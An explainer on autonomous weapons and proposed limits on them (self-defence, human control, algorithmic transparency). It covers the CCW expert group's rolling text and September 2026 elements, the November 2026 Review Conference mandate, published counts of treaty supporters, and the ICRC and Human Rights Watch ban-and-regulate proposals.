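# Limits on autonomous weapons: self-defence, human control and algorithmic transparency

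## Autonomous weapons and the three proposed limits

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without intervention by a human operator. Diplomats usually call them lethal autonomous weapon systems, or LAWS, and campaigners call them killer robots. The weapons are older than either name. Fleming (2025), in *Why we should limit the autonomy of AI-enabled weapons*, traces them back to the Mark 24 "Fido", an American torpedo that used microphones to home in on German U-boats from 1943. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. The proposals concern, among other things, who may use them and in what kind of war, how much a person must be involved, and how well people can understand and check the software.

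### What makes a weapon autonomous

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on what it does after someone switches it on. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation regarded as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, describes a weapon that "self-initiates a strike" when its sensors detect something that fits "a generalized target profile", as quoted in AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability*. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the Group of Governmental Experts that negotiates on the subject (GGE on LAWS), covers any combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The group settled on a similar final characterisation in September 2026.

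A target profile is the set of sensed characteristics, such as shape, heat or a radar emission, that triggers the attack. People write the profile but do not choose the particular object that is attacked, and the weapon still counts as autonomous under the rolling text. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out that the people who configure and launch such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or where and when. They also consider the word "lethal" misleading, since whether anyone dies depends on how a force uses the weapon.

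The functional definition does not require artificial intelligence. The researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde told Rabechault and Zamora, in the AFP report *'A moral red line'*, that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it". Some writers use the word more narrowly. Heyns (2017) calls a system "automatic" if it responds to its surroundings in predictable ways, and "autonomous" if it may sometimes act in ways nobody foresaw. He would presumably class a mine as automatic. The functional definition covers both kinds of system, so the predictability of each weapon has to be considered separately.

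Remotely piloted drones and software that only recommends targets do not count as autonomous weapons. A drone may navigate by software, but a person chooses what it hits. When software recommends targets, people still decide whether to fire, at least formally. The best-known example of such software is Lavender, an Israeli system that, according to press investigations relayed by Vesti.bg's *ООН настоява за ограничения на автономните оръжия*, let the army find and track thousands of targets in Gaza linked to Hamas. De Roucy-Rochegonde asked AFP's reporters how anyone would ensure that an operator exercises judgement instead of just approving the machine's recommendations. A limit that applies only to autonomous weapons does not address that problem.

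Soldiers use the term last-mile autonomy for a middle ground between piloted and autonomous drones. An operator finds and designates a target, and software keeps the drone locked on it for the final seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that Russia and Ukraine both use this routinely. It contrasts the practice with a Russian strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, in which operators reportedly sent about six drones towards a petrol station without designating a target there. The drones had no antennas for reaching an operator. One drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise, but the drone missed and exploded beside an apartment building, killing three people. The account comes from a New York Times investigation and relies on wreckage examined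 by Ukrainian commanders and specialists, so one side in the war supplied much of the evidence.

### One engagement, step by step

An autonomous weapon attacks in four steps. A person activates it, its sensors collect data on the surroundings, its software compares the data with the target profile, and the weapon attacks if they match.

A ship's close-in gun, for example, shoots down missiles shortly before they would hit. Officers who expect an attack set it to fire automatically. Its radar tracks approaching objects, and its software compares each one's speed, direction and other properties with a target profile. The gun fires at any object that fits, typically something small closing fast on the ship. The crew's main decisions are whether to turn on the automatic mode and for how long. After that they watch, and can stop the gun if they spot a mistake in time. Laurent Gisel, who heads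 the ICRC's weapons unit, told AFP that when the target is a very fast missile, soldiers oversee the system but do not approve each strike (Head Topics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). He thought the risks relatively limited on the high seas, where the missiles have identifiable signatures.

A loitering munition goes through the same steps over a much longer time and a larger area. It is a flying weapon that searches an area and dives onto what it finds, and the kind Gisel discussed looks for enemy radars. Before launch, the crew can choose the target profile (the emissions of a certain type of radar), the search area and the length of the search. The munition then dives when it detects a matching signal. A person can intervene between launch and impact only if the weapon has a radio link and an abort function, and the link survives jamming. A matching signal provides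 very little of the information a commander would want. Gisel warned that a radar may stand on infrastructure that civilians also use, and that the weapon may still detonate there.

The gun's crew decides minutes or hours before the shot about a patch of sea it can observe, whereas the munition's crew has to assume what will later be in a place it may not see. Several measures in the rolling text address this problem. Under them, states should restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and ensure that they can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself.

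Military writers sort these arrangements by where the person stands relative to the "loop" of finding and attacking a target. Newsbomb's *SOS από τον ΟΗΕ για τα αυτόνομα όπλα*, a Greek explainer, gives the usual scheme:

- With a human in the loop, the system finds, tracks and proposes targets, and only the operator can order fire.
- With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches in real time and can call the attack off. Automated air and missile defences mostly work this way.
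- With the human out of the loop, the weapon searches, identifies and attacks with nobody able to intervene or recall it.

The scheme is useful, but Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) rightly cautions that these are not agreed legal classes. Newsbomb uses the name LAWS only for the third arrangement. The chair of the Geneva expert group took a wider view. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he told delegates on 4 September 2026 that what matters is what a system is capable of doing. For example, a ship's gun that can fire by itself has that capability whether or not a sailor is watching.

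Reports disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in August 2026, says that fully autonomous anti-missile systems are already in service on warships. A report by the monitoring group Autonomous Weapons Watch, summarised by Vesti.bg, found that no weapon in routine operation that month ran fully autonomously from radar detection to the hit. The two can both be true if the second report leaves out weapons with a supervising crew, which probably explains the disagreement.

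### The legal minimum

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to any use of these weapons in war. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the three rules that matter most here: each attack must distinguish military objectives from civilians, satisfy proportionality and take feasible precautions.

- Distinction: a crew may fire on a tank, but not on the school bus behind it.
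- Proportionality: a commander may not blow up one parked army truck if the blast will probably kill the families in the flats above it.
- Precautions: if a bridge carries civilian traffic by day and none at night, and waiting costs the attacker nothing, the attacker waits.

Of the three, distinction looks the most like a sensing problem, and a missile at sea is an easy case. People are harder to distinguish because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight gains legal protection, and Gisel worries that this may happen after activation and before the shot, without the weapon detecting it. Proportionality requires comparing expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, which have no common unit. Human Rights Watch (2016) stressed that soldiers make this comparison during operations as well as when planning the battle. A weapon that attacks hours after launch acts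 on a judgement that someone made using older information.

The law also applies before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each party to conduct a weapons review, which checks whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The rolling text would also have states review later modifications that significantly affect how a weapon finds and engages targets. However, each state reviews its own weapons, and the draft makes any exchange of practice voluntary, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. The treaty duty binds only parties to the protocol. Türkiye, which is not a party, stated for the record in September 2026 that each state conducts reviews according to its own obligations.

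Other law besides IHL also applies to autonomous weapons. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary* argues that IHL would not be the primary legal framework for many of their uses, and devotes part of its analysis to sentry weapons and human rights law. The rules on killing are stricter for a gun that guards a border in peacetime than for one at a front line.

Boulanin and colleagues derive three conditions from IHL for the use of an autonomous weapon. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects reliably, administer its operation so that those effects stay within the law, and trace what happened back to the people responsible. But they find that IHL does not settle, in general, how much of the work a person must do. Some states and experts read the law as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the outcome is lawful. Others think it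 requires human judgement as such. Much of the argument for new limits starts from this unresolved question.

### The convention and its consensus rule

States have argued about the gap mainly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. Its specific rules are in attached protocols, which cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. A treaty on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. The parties held informal expert meetings from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

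The CCW decides by consensus, so one objection among its 128 parties can stop a proposal. In October 2026, a committee of the UN General Assembly, where states do vote, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to back a call for CCW parties to negotiate rules. The United States, Russia and Israel were among the five, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons* (2026). In November the same question came before the CCW's review conference, where the opponents' consent was necessary. The conference president said some delegations would not accept the verb "negotiate", so the experts' mandate is to "develop" an instrument instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The work will run through 2027 and 2028, and whether the result will be binding remains open.

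Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), accused some states of "weaponizing" consensus against progress. Her complaint has force, given the vote. But the consensus rule also means that any text adopted has the assent of the states most likely to build these weapons. If a treaty were adopted without consensus, its opponents could decline to join. The expert group did adopt its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

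### Three limits and four weapons

The self-defence limit would let only states use autonomous weapons, and only in self-defence against an armed attack, as Article 51 of the UN Charter allows. The human-role limit would require a person to have a strong role in deploying the weapon, with enough knowledge, time and power to decide for themselves whether to use force. The transparency limit would require that people can understand and check the algorithms that pick targets.

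The three limits address different concerns. Reserving the weapons for states addresses the UN human rights office's fear, reported by Anews, that armed groups and criminal organisations will obtain weapons that target people. The human-role limit concerns what type and degree of human control is required in practice, the central question of a joint project by SIPRI (2020) and the ICRC. The transparency limit addresses the concern in *Algorithmic fog of war* that armed forces have strong incentives to adopt opaque models, which trade transparency for performance, and that using these models may not conform to IHL.

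A weapon can meet any two of these limits and fail the third. An invading navy may run its close-in guns with an attentive crew and fully documented software, but it fails the self-defence limit because it is the aggressor. An invaded state may lay mines whose entire algorithm is a pressure plate, but nobody controls them once they are in the ground. The same state may fly an interceptor drone over an empty field for two minutes, with an operator ready to abort, while its vision software works in a way nobody can explain. The human-role and transparency limits are somewhat related, because an operator who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do has little control over it.

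The table shows how the limits apply to four systems. A "learned" vision system is trained on example images to identify what to attack, without a programmer writing the rule.

| System | Self-defence only | Strong human role | Algorithm open to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based close-in gun on a ship | Depends on the war: the gun protects an aggressor's ship equally well | Feasible through activation and supervision; no time to approve each shot | Easiest case: engineers can write out the rules and test them |
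| Anti-radar loitering munition | Depends on the war: a state under attack may need to strike enemy radars | Strong before launch; afterwards only with a working link | The signal match is checkable, but it omits who else uses the site |
| Drone interceptor with learned vision | Depends on the war, although the task is defensive | Feasible if the operator has time and a link to abort | Hardest case: no written rule to read, so checkers rely heavily on tests |
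| Anti-personnel sentry gun | Depends on the war, and on whose land the gun stands | Feasible with a guard on watch; if the guard must approve each shot, the gun is no longer working autonomously | A heat-and-movement rule is readable and still blind to surrender |

All four answers in the first column are the same because compliance with the self-defence limit depends on the war and hardly at all on the weapon, so an engineer cannot design a gun to comply with it. This limit is easily confused with one that allows only defensive systems, meaning weapons that stop incoming attacks. That limit would allow the ship's gun and the interceptor regardless of who started the war. Compliance with the human-role limit depends mostly on how a force deploys the weapon, and compliance with the transparency limit on how its makers designed it.

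None of the three limits distinguishes weapons that target people from those that target objects. A state under attack could arguably satisfy all three by posting a sentry gun on its own soil, with simple software and a guard at the controls. Yet the ICRC wants an outright ban on autonomous weapons that target people, as well as on those with unpredictable effects. ICRC (2018) suggested that the ethical boundary may already lie between targeting objects and targeting people, which would help explain why forces had mostly used autonomous weapons against incoming projectiles, vehicles, aircraft and ships.

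The three limits have little official backing as a package. A European Parliament resolution of January 2021 comes nearest. According to the Parliament's summary, autonomous weapons should be used only as a last resort and are lawful only under strict human control. The fuller text on Parltrack, a site that follows the Parliament's files, adds that it must be possible to identify the human responsible for a decision. These provisions cover the human-role limit and part of the transparency limit, but "last resort" is weaker than self-defence, since an aggressor can also run out of other options. The Geneva rolling text is similar. It requires human judgement and control and asks for testing and for interfaces that operators can understand, but it has no self-defence clause.

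## What states had agreed on paper by November 2026

By late November 2026, the 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, some rules for using them, and a mandate to keep drafting until 2028. None of this added legal obligations to those that already existed. The parties dropped several stronger provisions during the drafting, some in the last two days.

The description grew out of the rolling text, first proposed in 2024 by Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert group. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists later versions from December 2025 and June 2026, draft final reports from July and 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The December version shows what the group had provisionally accepted before its last year of bargaining, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached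 consensus".

### The rolling text of December 2025

The December text of the GGE on LAWS starts from the functional definition of an autonomous weapon and adds that a weapon still counts if it only injures people or damages objects. The text also leaves room to exclude some types of system later, which would suit a state that wanted to exempt its missile defences, for example.

Under the general principles, the duties of international humanitarian law fall on states and people, not on machines. Where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience", an old formula from the laws of war.

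The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. States may not use autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that are inherently indiscriminate, or that nobody could use in compliance with IHL, and they may not direct any autonomous weapon at civilians. The most demanding prohibition covers weapons whose "effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL".

A commander has to both anticipate a weapon's effects and limit them. If a munition reliably attacks every radar of a certain type within 100 kilometres, its crew can anticipate in general what it will do but has barely limited it. Confining a drone with erratic vision software to a single field limits its effects, but the crew still cannot tell what it will hit there.

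The test depends on the circumstances of use, so the same munition could pass the test when used over open sea and fail it when used over a town. The clause therefore outlaws particular uses but no type of weapon, whereas the ICRC wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons altogether. Because the standard is whatever IHL requires, a state that considers existing law sufficient can accept the clause without changing its behaviour.

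Under one clause, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, except for a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures.

On the human role, the text lays down that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of a weapon comply with international law. It then lists measures that states "should" take:

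- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations and ethical considerations receive due regard.
- Ensure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
- Ensure that the system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
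- Ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

For example, the crew of a loitering munition that hunts radars might enter one type of radar emission, a search box of ten kilometres by ten, a limit of forty minutes and a maximum of one strike. In flight the munition may choose its route and which signal to inspect first. It must not learn that command trucks tend to park beside radars and then start attacking trucks. If it finds nothing in forty minutes, it disables itself.

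However, the text sets no numerical limits. A crew that confines a weapon to an area the size of a province for two days has still restricted its area and duration. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the crew can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, which each state would judge for its own forces. The list is advisory, since states only "should" follow it. Under a separate clause, states "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when designing, developing and using the weapons.

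The remaining parts cover the time before and after an attack. Besides the weapons reviews, states should run realistic tests, train operators, and counter automation bias, which is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. They must also have internal procedures for investigating possible violations of IHL after an attack, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

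### The elements adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report on the night of Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September. Both dates can be right because the chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that keeps the official date from changing. Italy's disarmament mission (2026) reported that all 128 parties had agreed on the elements. Under the consensus rule, this means that no party blocked them, which is weaker than 128 endorsements.

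The characterisation, now paragraph 25, covers any system that "is capable of" the autonomous functions. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the chair's statement on capability, some delegations had wanted to define the weapons by their designed purpose or primary function, but the group did not adopt this. Under such a definition, a manufacturer could have kept a missile outside the category by selling it as operator-guided and treating its autonomous mode as a backup. On the chair's reading, the backup mode is enough to make the missile an autonomous weapon. The broad wording also covers ship's guns that navies already rely on, which probably makes strict rules harder to agree.

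The chair also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which sets the lower limit of the definition. The definition apparently excludes a system if the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined the group, such as a particular formation they identified. It covers the system if they supply only a category and the system determines which members to attack.

So a crew that spots a column of six tanks and fires missiles that divide the six among themselves is probably not using an autonomous weapon in this sense. It is using one if it sends the same missiles to search a valley for tanks. Last-mile drones would not count as autonomous weapons, since an operator designates their target. Some cases are harder to classify, such as when an officer orders an attack on a battalion that has just entered a forest. The officer has identified a formation, but software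 may have to work out which vehicles in the forest belong to it.

The wording on the human role also changed, from "human judgement and control" in the December version to a phrase that Türkiye gave at the September meeting as "control and human judgment". The word "human" covers both nouns in the older phrase but strictly only judgement in the newer one, so one could argue that software or a pre-set boundary can supply the control. Human Rights Watch nevertheless takes the adopted text to affirm that the law requires both human control and human judgement.

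Türkiye put a much narrower reading on record. In its view, the phrase sets no standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. Türkiye also reads the clause on mission parameters as permitting autonomous functions, including for the system's own protection, within parameters that a person authorised earlier.

Several provisions disappeared between December and September. The table draws on Human Rights Watch's list, the chair's explanation of his last full draft in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and a working paper the ICRC (2026) submitted in August.

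| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 | Practical difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | Human Rights Watch finds no reference to design and development | The rules concentrate on use, although weapons reviews remain |
| Body of law | "International law, in particular IHL" | Only IHL, according to Human Rights Watch | The text offers little on policing or guarding a border in peacetime |
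| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Gone, according to Human Rights Watch | A commander need only ask whether an attack is lawful |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL | The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September | No separate limit on production or export |
| Targets | Restriction to "military objects" | The ICRC was still asking in August for a restriction to military objectives by nature | A bridge that an army uses could be a target, as well as a tank |

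The chair later told delegates that the human-role requirement serves compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' transcript of the preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. That phrase covers somewhat more than international humanitarian law, because parts of human rights law also apply in war, so the narrowing may be less severe than Human Rights Watch suggests.

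The December phrase "military objects" differs from the ICRC's formula, which would limit targets to military objectives by nature. These are military in themselves, as a warship is, while a bridge becomes a military objective only through its use, purpose or location. The ICRC's request implies that the July draft already lacked this restriction, so states did not remove it in the final week's bargaining. Nothing in the chair's account of the adopted elements suggests that they added it.

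The chair deleted the paragraph on manufacture and left the matter to possible future negotiations. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as sounding like a treaty, and he thought "should" might weaken obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. Armenia had wanted the text to address transfers of the weapons and their diversion to other users.

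On 3 September, Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum basis and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Armenia welcomed safeguards on reliability that afternoon, but Human Rights Watch found that the final text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

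The elements have little legal force of their own. France reminded the meeting that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Türkiye declared that every "must" reflects existing obligations, to the extent that each state has them, and opposed using the group's work as a basis for a binding instrument. These statements make it hard for a lawyer to cite the elements as proof that all parties had accepted a new duty. The elements are mainly useful as a starting draft, since they give states a shared definition and a structure of prohibitions and regulations. Human Rights Watch considered this enough to start negotiations, despite the cuts.

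### The Review Conference

The expert group recommended that the Seventh Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Diplomats argued over the second point for the next two months.

*AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a cross-regional group of seven states made the first proposal, calling for 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the responsible committee, proposed a slower schedule of 15 negotiating days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by the end of the talks. Both proposals called for a protocol, which matters because a CCW protocol binds the states that join it. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign coalition, wanted a one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate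 that aimed for less than a protocol.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, broadly holding that existing law is enough. According to the NPR story *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, published by WGCU, the United States proposed to spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines. Russia had told the preparatory meeting in September that the expert group should remain a forum for discussions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

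On 29 October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons ...". The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against. The Assembly has no authority over the convention's parties, so the resolution could not require them to negotiate. The word "instrument" leaves open whether the result should be legally binding, so a state could vote for the resolution without wanting a treaty.

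The Review Conference opened on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Diplomats told the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to procedural rules. The final session lasted until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, and negotiators spent hours of that night on a few words.

One of the words was "negotiate". The conference president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, spoke only of some delegations, but Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, names Russia as the state that refused to accept the word in the final report. Løvold is a critic of the consensus rule, but InfoCom also reports that Russian opposition weakened the outcome.

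States agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Yeni Şafak, relying on the Swiss broadcaster RTS, uses "develop", which is probably a translation of the same verb. The expert group has two years, and Anews reports that it will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. She also acknowledged that the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told InfoCom that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

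### How many states want a treaty

Published counts of supporters range from 42 to 163 because they measure different things at different times. Three count states ready to negotiate, mostly on the basis of the expert group's text. The earliest of these is in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (Moyes, 2025), published by the campaign group Article 36, and the later ones are from Stop Killer Robots (2026) and Human Rights Watch. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts supporters of binding law, which is a stronger position.

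| Date | States | What they supported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Formal negotiations based on the group's draft | Moyes |
| August 2026 | Over 70, including 66 CCW parties | Negotiations based on the group's draft | Stop Killer Robots |
| September 2026 | 76, including 70 CCW parties | Moving to negotiations | Human Rights Watch |
| 29 October 2026 | 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" | Løvold |
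| November 2026, during the conference | At least 50 | A strict timetable for binding rules | WGCU |
| November 2026, mid-conference | 98 | A legally binding instrument | Stop Killer Robots |
| November 2026, after the conference | About 100 | Binding rules within a short time | InfoCom |

The first three rows show support growing within a year, although all three come from organisations that campaign for a treaty. The group of 42 included France, Germany and twelve other NATO members, so some supporters have substantial armed forces. Britain was not in the group, although it had repeatedly called the CCW its preferred forum.

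The October resolution received 163 votes in favour, and three weeks later the campaign listed 98 states as supporters of a binding instrument, so at least 65 of the states that voted for the resolution were not on the list. Some may not have declared a position. Others may want talks but be undecided about the result, or prefer guidelines. The 70 CCW parties that Human Rights Watch counted in September are about 55 per cent of the convention's membership. That is enough to win an ordinary vote, but under the convention's consensus rule a majority cannot adopt a decision by itself.

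### What the mandate commits states to

The previous mandate, from 2023, required the experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". The new one requires them to elaborate the instrument itself, so they should now be writing a complete document. This is some progress, but it commits states only to taking part in a drafting exercise in 2027 and 2028, which can fail without anyone breaching the mandate.

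The noun probably matters more than the choice between "elaborate" and "negotiate". Schialer's draft would have had the experts produce a "draft protocol". The mandate's term, "an instrument", can mean a protocol, a political declaration or a set of voluntary guidelines. The United States could therefore spend two years working towards guidelines while Austria worked towards a treaty, and both would be acting within the mandate.

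A single state can block a binding result at several stages. The experts must agree by consensus on a text and on recommending that it become a protocol. A later meeting of the CCW parties must adopt it, again by consensus. Each state then decides for itself whether to join. Løvold expects delaying tactics at the adoption stage, and the CCW's record offers some support for this view. Its parties agreed to ban blinding laser weapons in 1995, but their most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

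The content is also open. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons IHL can prohibit and which ones states can regulate instead. This matches the two-part structure of the September elements, but any delegation can still reopen them. Supporters could try to restore the paragraph on manufacture, since the chair set it aside for future negotiations, and opponents could try to cut more of the text.

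### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules could instead negotiate among themselves. Human Rights Watch (2022) argued for this after the 2021 review conference, which it took as evidence that the CCW was no longer a useful forum for the issue. It proposed a process with a firm deadline and wide participation, in which states would decide every question of procedure and substance by majority vote. On the day the 2026 conference ended, the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) called for taking the issue outside the CCW. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officers also want states to prepare for that possibility.

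The precedent is the Ottawa Convention on landmines. Countries frustrated with the pace of consensus talks negotiated their own treaty outside the UN process, so they did not have to give up provisions to keep opponents in the talks. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could restore the duties on design and manufacture, cover policing as well as war, and restrict targets as the ICRC wants.

But such a treaty would not bind the states that stayed out, which would very likely include the United States, Russia and Israel. Campaigners hope it would still influence them. The United States never ratified the Ottawa Convention but still reduced its landmine stockpiles over time, according to WGCU's story. That is one case, and it does not show that the treaty caused the reduction. Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise than landmines, which are recognisable. A drone that chose its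 own target can look just like one that a pilot steered, so outsiders would often struggle to prove that a state had done what the treaty condemns.

Moving the talks out of the CCW would also have diplomatic drawbacks. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the subject in other forums would be counterproductive, Britain called the CCW "uniquely suited" to it, and China wants rules to develop within the convention. Some of the 163 states that voted for negotiations in the CCW might not follow, and it is unknown how many would join a rival process without the main military powers.

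Treaty supporters can draft in Geneva until 2028 while preparing an alternative, and a credible alternative might make opponents more willing to compromise. But a two-year mandate also risks giving hesitant governments a reason to wait while armed forces buy and deploy more of the weapons that a treaty would have to restrict.

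## The case for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

The organisations that campaign hardest for a treaty want to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. The elements that states adopted in September 2026 contain a weaker ban on unpredictable weapons and some of the restrictions, but nothing on targeting people.

The ICRC had called for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015 but left open whether they should be law, policy or shared practice. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) settled on binding rules and set out the standard version of the proposal to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It still holds that position, and in August 2026 Gisel told reporters that it was not calling for a ban on all autonomous weapons, according to Larson (2026) in *World must rein in autonomous weapons*.

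### The two bans and the restrictions

The ICRC's first ban covers weapons whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or because of how a force uses them. The second covers anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which people design or use to attack human beings directly. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC's position paper of December 2025 proposes these restrictions:

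- They may attack only military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars.
- Their users must limit the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- They may operate only where civilians and civilian objects are absent.
- A person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, as far as this is feasible. If it is not, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

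The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) turned two of these proposals into clauses. Paragraph 35 bis would prohibit states from developing or using autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", almost the same wording the 1997 landmine treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. It would also cover any weapon whose target profile otherwise represents a person, such as a drone with a camera trained to recognise human figures. Paragraph 36(b) bis would restrict use to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC considered the draft good enough to start negotiations even without these clauses, but wanted a treaty to do more than restate existing law.

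Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) reaches a similar result from a different starting point, a general duty to "maintain meaningful human control over the use of force". It then proposes two bans on development, production and use. One covers systems that by their nature lack such control, including learning systems with unpredictable effects, and the other systems that select people by data such as weight, heat or sound. Positive obligations would keep all remaining systems under meaningful human control. Because the general duty covers the use of force rather than a type of weapon, it would also apply to police work and to software that helps choose targets earlier in the process. The ICRC's December paper leaves such software aside.

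Stop Killer Robots supports the same ban on anti-personnel systems. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries in August that had expressed support for a binding instrument, although the campaign's November list had only 98, presumably because the criteria differed. Neither number measures support for the two bans, and the campaign complained that states had not addressed anti-personnel weapons in the Geneva text. A government can therefore want a treaty and still want to keep the option of an autonomous sentry gun. These governments' shared position is less specific. In 2022, for example, 70 states told the General Assembly that people must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement when they use weapons.

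The campaign also pointed to a way around the consensus rule. It says that under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority of parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states.

### Weapons that their users cannot predict

International humanitarian law already prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires. The ICRC argues that a crew that does not know what will set off its weapon can do neither, and compares using such a weapon to firing blind.

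The December paper explains what a commander would have to know to use an autonomous weapon lawfully. Lawyers disagree about when an attack by such a weapon begins. In the ICRC's view it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can judge whether the attack is lawful. On this view, the commander must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active. This is manageable for a munition that searches for one type of radar over an empty stretch of sea for forty minutes, but close to impossible if the software changes its own target profile in flight.

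The ICRC expects many learning systems and some swarms to fail this test. A swarm's drones react to one another, so the group may behave in ways its designers never saw, and a commander would have to rely on probabilities alone. Artillery crews also rely on probabilities, because shells scatter, but they have measured the scatter on a firing range. An enemy will try to confuse a swarm in ways that nobody has reproduced on a range.

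The line between weapons to ban and weapons to regulate is hard to draw. The ICRC accepts that every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, since its user does not know the specific target, and asks only for "a reasonable degree of certainty". One commentator told Defense One (2021) that if states adopted the ICRC's ideas, the debate would turn to what an "unpredictable autonomous weapon" is. Without an agreed threshold, each state could decide that its own weapons are predictable enough.

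### Wounded and surrendering soldiers

The legal argument for banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons is that people gain protection from attack quickly and in ways that are hard to recognise. Soldiers who surrender or are seriously wounded may not be attacked, but the law prescribes no single sign of surrender. According to the December paper, France and Belgium are among the states that treat a white flag as surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards enemy lines to get help.

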